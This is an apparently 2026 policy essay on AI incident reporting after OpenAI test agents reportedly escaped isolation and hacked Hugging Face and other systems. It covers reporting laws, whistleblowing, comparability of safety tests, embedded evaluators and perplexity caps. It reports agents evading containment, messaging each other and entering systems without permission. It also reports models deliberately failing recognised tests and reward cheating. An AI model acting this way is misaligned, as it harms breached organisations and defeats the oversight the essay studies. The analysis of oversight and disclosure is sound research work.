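On 29 September The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives in writing, months before the models escaped, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no safeguards in response. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening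 of the article.

The newspaper saw the messages, so there is little reason to doubt that the employees gave the warning. The claim that nothing changed afterwards is weaker because it rests on anonymous staff accounts. A longer summary in Chinese, 凤凰网's *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), adds that independent researchers had found ways to read OpenAI's internal messages, its code and users' conversations with ChatGPT. They said OpenAI dismissed them at first.

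According to 凤凰网, nobody had previously reported the exchange between the employees and the executives. OpenAI's August report describes in great detail what the models did and which alerts staff misjudged. It says much less about why managers had accepted so little monitoring, though their decisions were at least as important. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

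OpenAI responded to the breaches by stopping or delaying work several times. On 25 July it halted all training and use of the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face breach. In August it delayed its largest training runs and the release of Astra. In late September it paused training on its most capable models and, according to 凤凰网, announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. A spokesperson told Mills that training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards and alignment improvements". Altman admitted that the company's review of past incidents had been slower than he would have liked.

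These pauses were expensive, so they are better evidence of good faith than any statement. But OpenAI decided when each one began and what would end it, and outsiders cannot check a condition like "when we are confident". Anthropic also paused some training after its own breaches, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

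### Was a norm of disclosure forming?

Each disclosure may have made the next one easier, so that developers were starting to expect candour of themselves and each other. Or they may have disclosed only what was about to become public anyway.

The Hugging Face case fits both explanations. Hugging Face had already found traces of OpenAI's systems in its own investigation, so OpenAI could not have hidden its role for long, but an honest company would also have disclosed it on the same day.

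Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence for a shared norm of disclosure. Anthropic searched for breaches because a rival had admitted one, found some that most of the victims had missed, published them within nine days of the rival's statement and asked others to do the same. However, Irregular also told developers about the problem in late July, and it is unclear whether Anthropic heard from Irregular before or after finding the cases itself. If it heard from Irregular first, it knew that an outside firm was aware of the problem, which makes the disclosure look somewhat less voluntary.

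Delays in disclosure grew longer, which suggests that disclosure was not getting easier. OpenAI took one day to disclose the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic took at most nine days, and Meta took perhaps two weeks. OpenAI then took six weeks to disclose the Medicare incident, and Google took seven weeks to disclose its own. The comparison is a little unfair, since the Hugging Face breach was the most serious and urgent. But disclosure should have been easy for Google. Three rivals had already disclosed incidents, which made it less embarrassing to do so, and Irregular said it had fixed its side of the problem weeks earlier. Google still said nothing publicly until a newspaper reported the incident, as we would expect under the second explanation.

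The Medicare breach counts against the second explanation, at least in its most cynical form. OpenAI told the agency about the breach when the agency was unaware of it, and nothing in the tabled documents suggests that the story was about to leak. Australian officials worried that the company would announce the breach before they were ready, so OpenAI may well have intended to make it public.

Developers now seem to accept that they should search their old test runs for breaches and tell the organisations whose systems their models entered. They don't yet seem to agree that they should do either quickly, or that they should tell the public without pressure from a journalist or a government.

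The norm may also be limited to a few companies. The four developers that Irregular identified do not include xAI or any Chinese company, and none of the breaches described here involved models from those companies. Little can be inferred from this, because their models may have behaved well, the companies may have used other testers, or they may never have searched their old test runs and so have nothing to disclose.

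## Which incidents should be reported, to whom and how fast?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California already had a law on reporting AI incidents, but it did not require OpenAI to report the breach. New York and Illinois had copied California's definition of an incident, so their laws, which take effect in 2027, would not have covered the breach either. The EU's definition is broader but may not apply to an unreleased model.

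A better reporting rule is hard to draft because a developer that monitors its models closely finds more misbehaviour than one that barely monitors them. A poorly designed rule can therefore make the more careful company look more dangerous.

### Definitions and deadlines

The Californian law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. According to its text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, a "critical safety incident" is any of these:

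1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

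To count as catastrophic, a risk must be able to contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat this definition almost word for word but set shorter deadlines. In the table below, "the four events" are the ones just listed.

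| Rule | Trigger | Clock | Recipient | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | The four events | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority, such as the police, for imminent danger | Exempt from public records requests; yearly anonymised totals from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
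| New York, from January 2027 | The four events | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | New office in the Department of Financial Services; an appropriate authority for imminent danger | Exempt; yearly anonymised totals from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | The four events | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Emergency management agency and attorney general; an appropriate authority for imminent danger | Exempt; yearly anonymised totals by 2029 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
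| EU AI Act, in force | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Authorities must protect trade secrets | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater |
| EU Code of Practice, for signatories | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | As under the act | Fines under the act |

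The New York duty was not yet in force in December 2026, since New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. The Illinois act takes effect on the same day, according to DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), though its rules on safety frameworks and audits do not apply until 2028.

When the reporting period starts matters about as much as how long it lasts. California's 15 days start when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company still working out what it has found can argue that they haven't begun. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI's staff dismissed an alarm on 27 June and did not identify the company's own agents as the intruders until 20 July. Under a reasonable-belief rule with a wider definition of an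 incident, a regulator could have argued that the reporting period started in June.

The penalties differ even more than the deadlines. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €30 billion could face an EU fine of up to €900 million, compared with $1 million in California for one failure to report. The three states require reports from anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but they penalise only developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

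### Why California's law missed the breaches

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it does not qualify under the categories for stolen weights or loss of control, even though OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents. It also fell far short of the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

The remaining possible ground for reporting is deception. OpenAI's agents got past a mechanism meant to isolate them and left one another messages during a test designed to measure hacking, not escape. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded this breach fell below the reporting threshold. A lawyer could argue that the agents' conduct was deception that showed a higher catastrophic risk, but breaking through a barrier isn't the same as deceiving the person who built it. The argument is weaker still for the breaches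 that began with Irregular's faulty test environment, where the models already had internet access and had no need to deceive anyone.

The gap resulted partly from late changes to the bill. A legislative analysis for the California State Assembly lists amendments that limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that legislators weakened the bill after the technology industry lobbied them.

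Governor Gavin Newsom had also vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have given developers 72 hours to report events that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. The July breach might well have qualified, though OpenAI could have disputed whether it "demonstrably" increased that risk. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

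California's law covers incidents involving internal use of a model, since its reporting form must include whether an incident involved such use. The gap therefore can't be explained by OpenAI not having released the model. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The breach may have appeared in one of those summaries, but they are confidential, and every three months is too infrequent for reporting a breach promptly.

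The EU's Code of Practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, which seem to include a cyberattack by a model. California's law generally requires a report only after an injury. But the European rules may not cover unreleased models, as California's law does, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. A developer could argue that this exemption covers a break-in by an experimental model, although signatories to the code are expected to manage risks throughout a model's life.

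### What OpenAI asked California to change

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information.

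The word "could" would bring in near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. The definition would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents. It would probably not cover the visa applications that Anthropic's test model submitted, or agents reading secrets in their own developer's systems, because neither clearly involves bypassing a third party's security. It is less clear that OpenAI wanted a wider duty to report. If California required monitoring but kept the injury threshold for reports, a developer that detected another breach like the one at Hugging Face could still keep it secret.

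Critics had reason to be suspicious. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against the same law a year earlier. Darren Kimura, a chief executive interviewed for the article, argued that large companies like OpenAI can absorb the cost of such rules more easily than their competitors. The request could also reassure regulators and investors after an embarrassing month.

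Even if all of this is true, the request can still be a good one. OpenAI was already paying for closer monitoring, which it described as causing "great cost and delays to frontier research". If the law made rivals pay too, they would gain less by skipping it, which would help both OpenAI and the survival of the norm. California could meet much of Kimura's objection by applying the monitoring duty only to developers above the existing $500 million revenue threshold. A more serious weakness is that OpenAI's definition fits its own most famous breach rather closely and omits several kinds of misbehaviour that might precede the next one.

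### Changes that governments are considering

In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes by 16 November, including expanded incident reporting, embedded auditors and a way to shut models down (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). Two days after that deadline, the state announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Changing the definition of an incident would probably require a new statute. Californian bills ordinarily take effect the following January, so one passed in 2027 would usually start in 2028, unless two-thirds of legislators agreed to treat it as urgent (Moses, 2026).

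*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines how California should carry out the existing law. It describes the law as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and the government verifies their claims. It concludes that California must ensure that the government receives enough information on serious incidents, and that early choices about how to sort this information will shape the state's approach for years. This seems right, since the state can't verify much about breaches that aren't reported to it. The people who design, enforce and follow these rules come from a small group. According to the report, one of its authors now works for California's Office of Emergency Services and another for Anthropic, while an adviser has joined OpenAI.

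None of the three bills that would create a federal AI regulator (FRONTIER, SAFE AI and MONITOR) had become law by early December, and any that do not pass before this Congress ends in January must be reintroduced in the next. A federal reporting rule could largely replace the state ones, because all three states allow developers to comply by following a federal rule that the state has approved as equivalent or stricter. New York would still want copies of the reports, and Illinois would accept only a federal rule that includes independent audits. But a federal rule that also required reports only after deaths or injuries could count as equivalent, which would extend the gap in the state rules to the whole country.

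The Medicare breach is a simple test for any draft of Australia's planned AI safety law. With a deadline of 72 hours or 15 days, a report would have been due well before OpenAI warned Services Australia, but neither deadline would have applied under the American definition, because nobody was hurt. Even if OpenAI had reported the breach to a regulator, the report might not have reached Services Australia, the only body that could fix the portal.

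### How the choices affect a careful developer

Suppose a developer's monitoring stops a model as it tries to log in to a hospital's server with a stolen password. If the law requires reports only of incidents that cause harm, the developer has nothing to report. That suits a careful company, which will seldom have to file a report, but nobody else learns from the near miss. If the law also covers near misses, the careful company reports this one and perhaps hundreds more, while a rival with no monitoring reports none and appears to have safer models. A near-miss rule is therefore fair only if the law also sets a minimum level of monitoring.

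An emergency office also needs a way to filter reports, because it would miss the important ones if it received tens of thousands separately. Developers could report quickly when a model enters a system without permission, or evades monitoring outside a test designed to provoke evasion, and report other incidents as periodic totals.

Reporting rules should cover internal models as well as released ones, because models are under the loosest control during testing, and most of the 2026 breaches occurred then. A rule limited to released models would have the advantage of rewarding careful developers for finding problems early, since they could fix them without telling anyone. Extending the rule would give those same developers most of the extra paperwork, because they keep the most complete logs. The extension is still justified, but legislators should expect developers to record less if the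 law doesn't specify what to record.

Developers can report incidents to a regulator, to rivals or to the public. A regulator can keep trade secrets confidential and order repairs, but it may be slow to warn anyone. Rivals can act on a warning at once. If Irregular's first affected client had told the others about the faulty test environment, those clients could have checked their own tests. But a careful developer's monitoring produces most of the warnings, and its rivals benefit without doing that work. Public reports let customers and voters judge a company, but the developer that looks hardest for incidents also gets the worst headlines.

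None of the three state laws requires a developer to notify an organisation whose systems its model has broken into. That organisation has the most urgent need to know, and the developer can warn it privately. Requiring this warning within a few days would do more immediate good than requiring a faster report to an emergency agency.

States also have to decide whether to name developers publicly. At present, regulators know who filed each report, but the public sees only anonymised totals. Aviation has long relied on confidential reports because people admit more when their admissions won't be made public. Anonymity protects careful developers that report a lot, but it also hides careless ones within the totals and prevents customers from rewarding good monitoring. It may also work poorly with so few companies. If five developers file reports and one describes an escaped coding agent, journalists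 will probably guess whose it was.

California offers no immunity to a developer that reports itself. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that an incident it failed to report will be discovered. The fine is at most $1 million, so the expected fine for staying silent is at most $100,000. If the developer expects a report to bring a lawsuit that costs $5 million, the fine isn't enough to make it report. Immunity would change this calculation, and it would benefit careful developers most because they find the most incidents to report.

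A reasonable compromise would exempt developers from regulatory fines for near misses that they report promptly, provided that they fix the cause. They could still face claims from people they had harmed, and fines for failures that they already knew about and ignored. Complete immunity would be too generous, because a reckless company could keep reporting incidents without fixing what caused them.

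### Why counts mislead

Suppose developer A logs 6,000 episodes of misbehaviour in 400,000 test runs, and developer B logs 1,000 in 20,000 runs. B's models misbehaved more than three times as often per run (5% against 1.5%), but a headline that used counts would make A look six times as bad.

A rule based on counts would penalize A for running more tests and reviewing the results. A could also lower its count to roughly 3,000 episodes by reviewing half as many runs, without making its models any safer.

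Rates are better, but they can mislead too. Suppose all of B's runs were stress tests, while only 20,000 of A's were.

| | A: episodes / runs | A: rate | B: episodes / runs | B: rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress tests | 5,000 / 20,000 | 25% | 1,000 / 20,000 | 5% |
| Ordinary runs | 1,000 / 380,000 | 0.26% | None | Unknown |
| All runs | 6,000 / 400,000 | 1.5% | 1,000 / 20,000 | 5% |

Now A looks worse in the only comparison that the figures allow. Its low overall rate came from a large number of easy runs.

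Suppose next that A's monitoring catches 90% of episodes in its stress tests and B's catches only 15%. The actual totals would then be about 5,600 episodes for A and 6,700 for B, making B worse again. The ranking has now changed several times even though the two companies' original reports stayed the same. It can change once more if A counts blocked attempts and B counts only successful ones, because their rates then measure different things.

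For a comparison to mean much, each report would need to contain:

- what the developer counts as an episode, and whether that includes failed attempts;
- how many runs there were, how many the developer reviewed, and how;
- an estimate of how many episodes the review misses, for instance from planting known examples and seeing how many it finds;
- separate figures for stress tests and ordinary runs, with the tools and internet access that the model had;
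- how serious the episodes were, and whether the model affected anyone outside the company;
- for serious cases, when the episode happened, when staff first saw signs of it, when they understood it, and when they told the affected party.

California's form has to include much less: the date, the reason the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. That is enough to alert an official to an emergency, but people will learn little from yearly totals of such reports about which developers, or even which practices, are safer.

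### Flaws that outsiders find

People outside the developer can also discover problems. California and the other two states let any member of the public report a critical safety incident, so Hugging Face could have filed a report if the breach had qualified. Officials must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

Most problems that outsiders find are flaws that haven't yet caused an incident. Security researchers usually handle these through coordinated disclosure, which means giving the owner time to fix the flaw before publishing it. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT would output passages from its training data, including personal details, if they asked it to repeat one word forever. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing.

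Many AI companies have no clear process for outsiders to report flaws, and their terms of service may forbid the testing that would reveal one. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, broad disclosure programmes with legal protection for researchers who follow agreed rules, and a shared system for sending each report to every company the flaw might affect. This system would be especially useful for tricks that work on several developers' models, since an outsider would not have to persuade each company separately.

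This has limits. A company can often repair a software bug completely, but a new safeguard may stop one version of a trick and leave many others working. For downloaded copies of an open-weight model, a waiting period may protect no one. A developer with a generous programme will also receive more reports than a hostile one, so ranking companies by the number of flaws reported will repeat the mistake of counting A's episodes.

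Somebody also has to take the reports seriously. Researchers said that OpenAI at first dismissed their warnings about its internal messages, and a shared centre that could press for a reply would have helped them.

### What staff can report

If a developer keeps no incident log, its staff can still report that fact. Whistleblowing is therefore one of the few channels that work better against a careless developer than a careful one.

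California's SB 53 prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or managers with authority over them or over the problem. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee monthly and show the reports to directors every quarter. SB 53 already contains this channel, although DWT presents it as an Illinois innovation. Illinois adds its emergency agency as a recipient of reports. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. In the EU, the AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, and the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

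The American protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices an escaped agent while working on something else may have to rely on weaker general laws. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had restricted who qualified. The law also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, although the press uncovered Google's breaches and the ignored warnings inside OpenAI.

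This special protection might not cover the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about poor monitoring. It would apply only if their jobs involved managing such risks and they had reasonable grounds to believe that the poor monitoring created a catastrophic danger or broke the law. They could most easily show a violation by pointing to a broken promise in OpenAI's own safety framework, which is harder to do if the framework is vague.

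## Can safety test results from different developers be compared?

Published scores are usually a poor basis for comparison. When one developer reports a lower score than another on a test of dangerous abilities, its model may be safer, or the developer may have put less effort into testing it. Developers will find it difficult to share a rule such as "add safeguards once a model can break into well-protected networks" if nobody can tell whose model has reached that point.

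### One model, two results

Developers A and B could test identical models for hacking ability and get different results. Suppose a break-in has two stages, getting past the outer defences and then taking over a server inside, and the models complete each stage 40% of the time when given an ordinary prompt. A tests the stages separately and gets 40%, while B tests whole break-ins and gets 40% of 40%, or 16%.

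The developers then make several more choices, each of which is defensible. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Choice | Developer A | A's score so far | Developer B | B's score so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Single stages | 40% | Whole break-ins | 16% |
| Effort to draw out abilities | Weeks of work on prompts | 50% | Ordinary prompt | 16% |
| Tools | Hacking software | 60% | None | 16% |
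| Attempts | Three; one success is enough | 94% | One | 16% |
| Safeguards | Off | 94% | On; they block half the tasks | 8% |
| Recognising a test | Never happens | 94% | Model spots a quarter of the remaining tests and fails them on purpose | 6% |
| Pass mark for "dangerous" | 50% | Dangerous | 20% | Not dangerous |

B has the stricter pass mark, but only A concludes that its model is dangerous. Neither score is a good estimate of what a determined attacker could do. Such an attacker would succeed about 74% of the time with A's prompts and tools, no safeguards, and three independent tries at the whole break-in.

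B had a reason to leave the safeguards on, since most customers of a closed model will use it with them in place. But B's score is little help in judging what would happen if someone stole the model or found a way around the safeguards. B also can't easily tell whether its model was unable to do a task or failed on purpose.

Developers face further choices when tests involve people. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps in a biological attack, with and without a model, to measure how much the model raises their success rate. Suppose one developer's model raises the rate from 10% to 30%, and another's raises it from 40% to 60% among novices with more training. Both gains are 20 percentage points, but the first developer could report that its model tripled the success rate, and the second that its model raised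 it by half.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. All six were already on the market, and the companies relaxed some safeguards for the tests. The tests mostly covered alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend, rather than skills such as hacking.

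Anthropic put the models into invented situations to see whether they would flatter users, help with crimes, protect themselves or undermine oversight. It found that o3 and o4-mini were on the whole at least as well aligned as its own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users do serious harm. Every model except o3 was sycophantic to some degree.

OpenAI tested whether the models obeyed their instructions, resisted jailbreaks, invented facts or schemed. The Claude models were slightly better than OpenAI's at following instructions but worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks. On some factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini refused much less often and made more errors.

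OpenAI credited the Claude models with recognising their own uncertainty but thought that so many refusals made them less useful. Which model looks better can depend on whether the tester counts errors as a share of all questions or only of those answered. Suppose one model refuses 70 questions out of 100 and gets 12 of the other 30 wrong, while a second refuses 10 and gets 30 wrong. The first makes fewer errors overall, but 40% of its answers are wrong, compared with 33% for the second.

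Neither company publicly rejected the other's main findings, and the testers supplied most of the caveats. Anthropic said it had not attempted an exact like-for-like comparison, partly because it knew its own models much better than OpenAI's. OpenAI found that its automated grader had misjudged some of the jailbreak results. Anthropic published results showing that an OpenAI model had outperformed its own on many of Anthropic's tests, which makes the exercise more credible. Anthropic also found that two widely used OpenAI models were too willing to help with misuse, and OpenAI replied that GPT-5, which it had just released, was better.

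Anthropic and OpenAI don't appear to have held a second round. Shortly before they published the results of the first, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude in a dispute over Anthropic's terms of service, though it said it would still allow safety testing. Rivals can withdraw this kind of cooperation at any time. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool in which one AI model plays the user and another grades the conversation, and tried it on 14 models from several developers. Anyone can use Petri to test different models on the same scenarios, but the default scenarios and grading rules still reflect Anthropic's idea of good behaviour.

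### Reporting standards and common tests

STREAM, a standard that a group of researchers published in August 2025, lists what a developer should disclose about each test in a model report. The list includes:

- which threat the test is relevant to, and what result would show that the model is or isn't dangerous;
- what the tasks are like and how the developer scores them;
- which version of the model it tested, with which safeguards, and how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities;
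- how many times it ran the test and how much the results varied;
- how well people or other models did on the same tasks.

If A and B had both followed STREAM, readers would have seen at once that 94% and 6% measured different things, but they still couldn't have converted one score into the other. A test can also be weak even if the developer describes it in full. STREAM's first version covers only chemical and biological tests. Publishing the tasks from these tests could help an attacker, so outsiders must take some of the description on trust.

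Common test sets go further by giving every model the same tasks, but they become less useful over time. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge exam on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model that hasn't learned the answer key can hardly score above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting results. Public tests also leak into training data. A common test set would remove only the difference in the first row of the table above, because A and B could still differ in effort, tools and attempts.

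A government institute can fix all of those problems by testing every developer's model in the same way. The American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. But institutes also have to keep their methods consistent with each other. When those two and Singapore's institute tested the same Meta model that November, they reported that small differences in method could affect the scores. Scores also depend on how much access developers give the institutes. Google DeepMind has let some outside testers turn its safety filters down or off, and a tester without that option may give an equally dangerous model a lower score.

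### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished models shortly before release. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the non-profit Apollo Research, argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which happened much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on factors outside the model, such as whether the company monitors every internal use, which no test of the model alone can measure.

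In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed that leading developers give independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he committed Anthropic to this whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same.

OpenAI announced its first four evaluators in November, and their terms are much narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site examination of OpenAI's own alignment tests, starting in early December, with access to a handful of models and their unedited reasoning. Transluce, a non-profit that takes no payment from OpenAI for the work, concedes that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant further requests, may ask for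 redactions, and does not allow Transluce to publish results on models that only OpenAI uses. But the evaluators can tell the public which requests OpenAI refused, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Apollo has six people and four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their developer's controls (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). By 4 December, it was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot and might have left Apollo unable to reach a definite answer (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). NPR also found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

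In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and points out that nobody forced the company to invite them. But he also notes that OpenAI linked the pilots to the White House accord, which requires an outside evaluator, and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He suspects that OpenAI is retreating from that pledge. His suspicion seems fair for now, though OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow up in early 2027 with broader access, which would be a good test of the pledge.

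There is less public evidence about what Anthropic's pledge has produced. METR has written a report using private information from the company, but the public version is redacted.

Even full access would not by itself make developers comparable. OpenAI's four evaluators are studying different questions at one company. METR, for instance, is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Goodfire is helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims, which would be a better basis for comparison. At OpenAI, one of those claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. If the same evaluator tested that claim at Anthropic and Google, with similar access, readers could compare the answers. Transluce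 will record its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard for evaluators, so that readers can check whether the access was similar.

### The dispute over perplexity

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers compare their models by a single number. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues for perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The less probability it gave to the token that actually comes next, the greater its surprise, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. The average surprise is called the loss, and

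perplexity = e^loss

OpenAI's loss has fallen from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to less than 0.8 for its newest models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. The company measures this loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity has fallen from about 2.7 to less than about 2.2. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

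Pachocki wants developers to agree not to pass certain limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He expects new transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but did not set the first limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman also called for agreed limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

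The proposal has advantages. Perplexity doesn't hit a ceiling as quickly as exam scores do, and a developer can measure it before anyone has thought of a test for the next dangerous skill. Rivals also learned from the published scores how far OpenAI had got. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure to base limits on.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss is a poor basis for a limit because it misses much of what makes models capable, and because limiting it could push developers towards a riskier kind of training.

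The most basic difficulty is that developers' loss figures are hard to compare. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so one company's text may be easier to predict. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which makes its loss per token look lower. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 800 on the same file. The one that divides the file into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, while the one that divides it into 1,250 has a loss of 0.64 and appears to have passed the point at which Pachocki expects new abilities.

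Developers could fix this part by measuring surprise per character on the same text, which an outside evaluator could keep secret so that nobody trains on it.

It is harder to fix the fact that loss ignores everything after pretraining. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a model learns to write code, solve problems and act as an assistant. Kaplan's post includes these figures for OpenAI's models, as summarised by 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*:

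| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit based on loss alone could have allowed nearly all of the progress made in that time.

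Anthropic's index adapts a public one by the research group Epoch AI but relies mostly on tests that Anthropic keeps private, so its scores don't match the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, an unofficial online summary. But the public index supports the same conclusion. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improve about 52% as fast as the best open-weight models do overall. If that holds for the leading developers, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

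A cap might also make that progress more dangerous. Kaplan warns that developers unable to improve pretraining would do more reinforcement learning, which can teach models to cheat for rewards. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) describes another of Anthropic's concerns, that developers could use the wait to find better ways to train.

Developers could also game a perplexity measurement. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. If one token in 1,000 contained a Z, and the model had a loss of 100 on each of those tokens, its average loss would rise by about 0.1. A developer could use this method to bring a model's loss back up from 0.70 to 0.80 without making the model much less useful. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*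 (2026) proves that the model with lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one.

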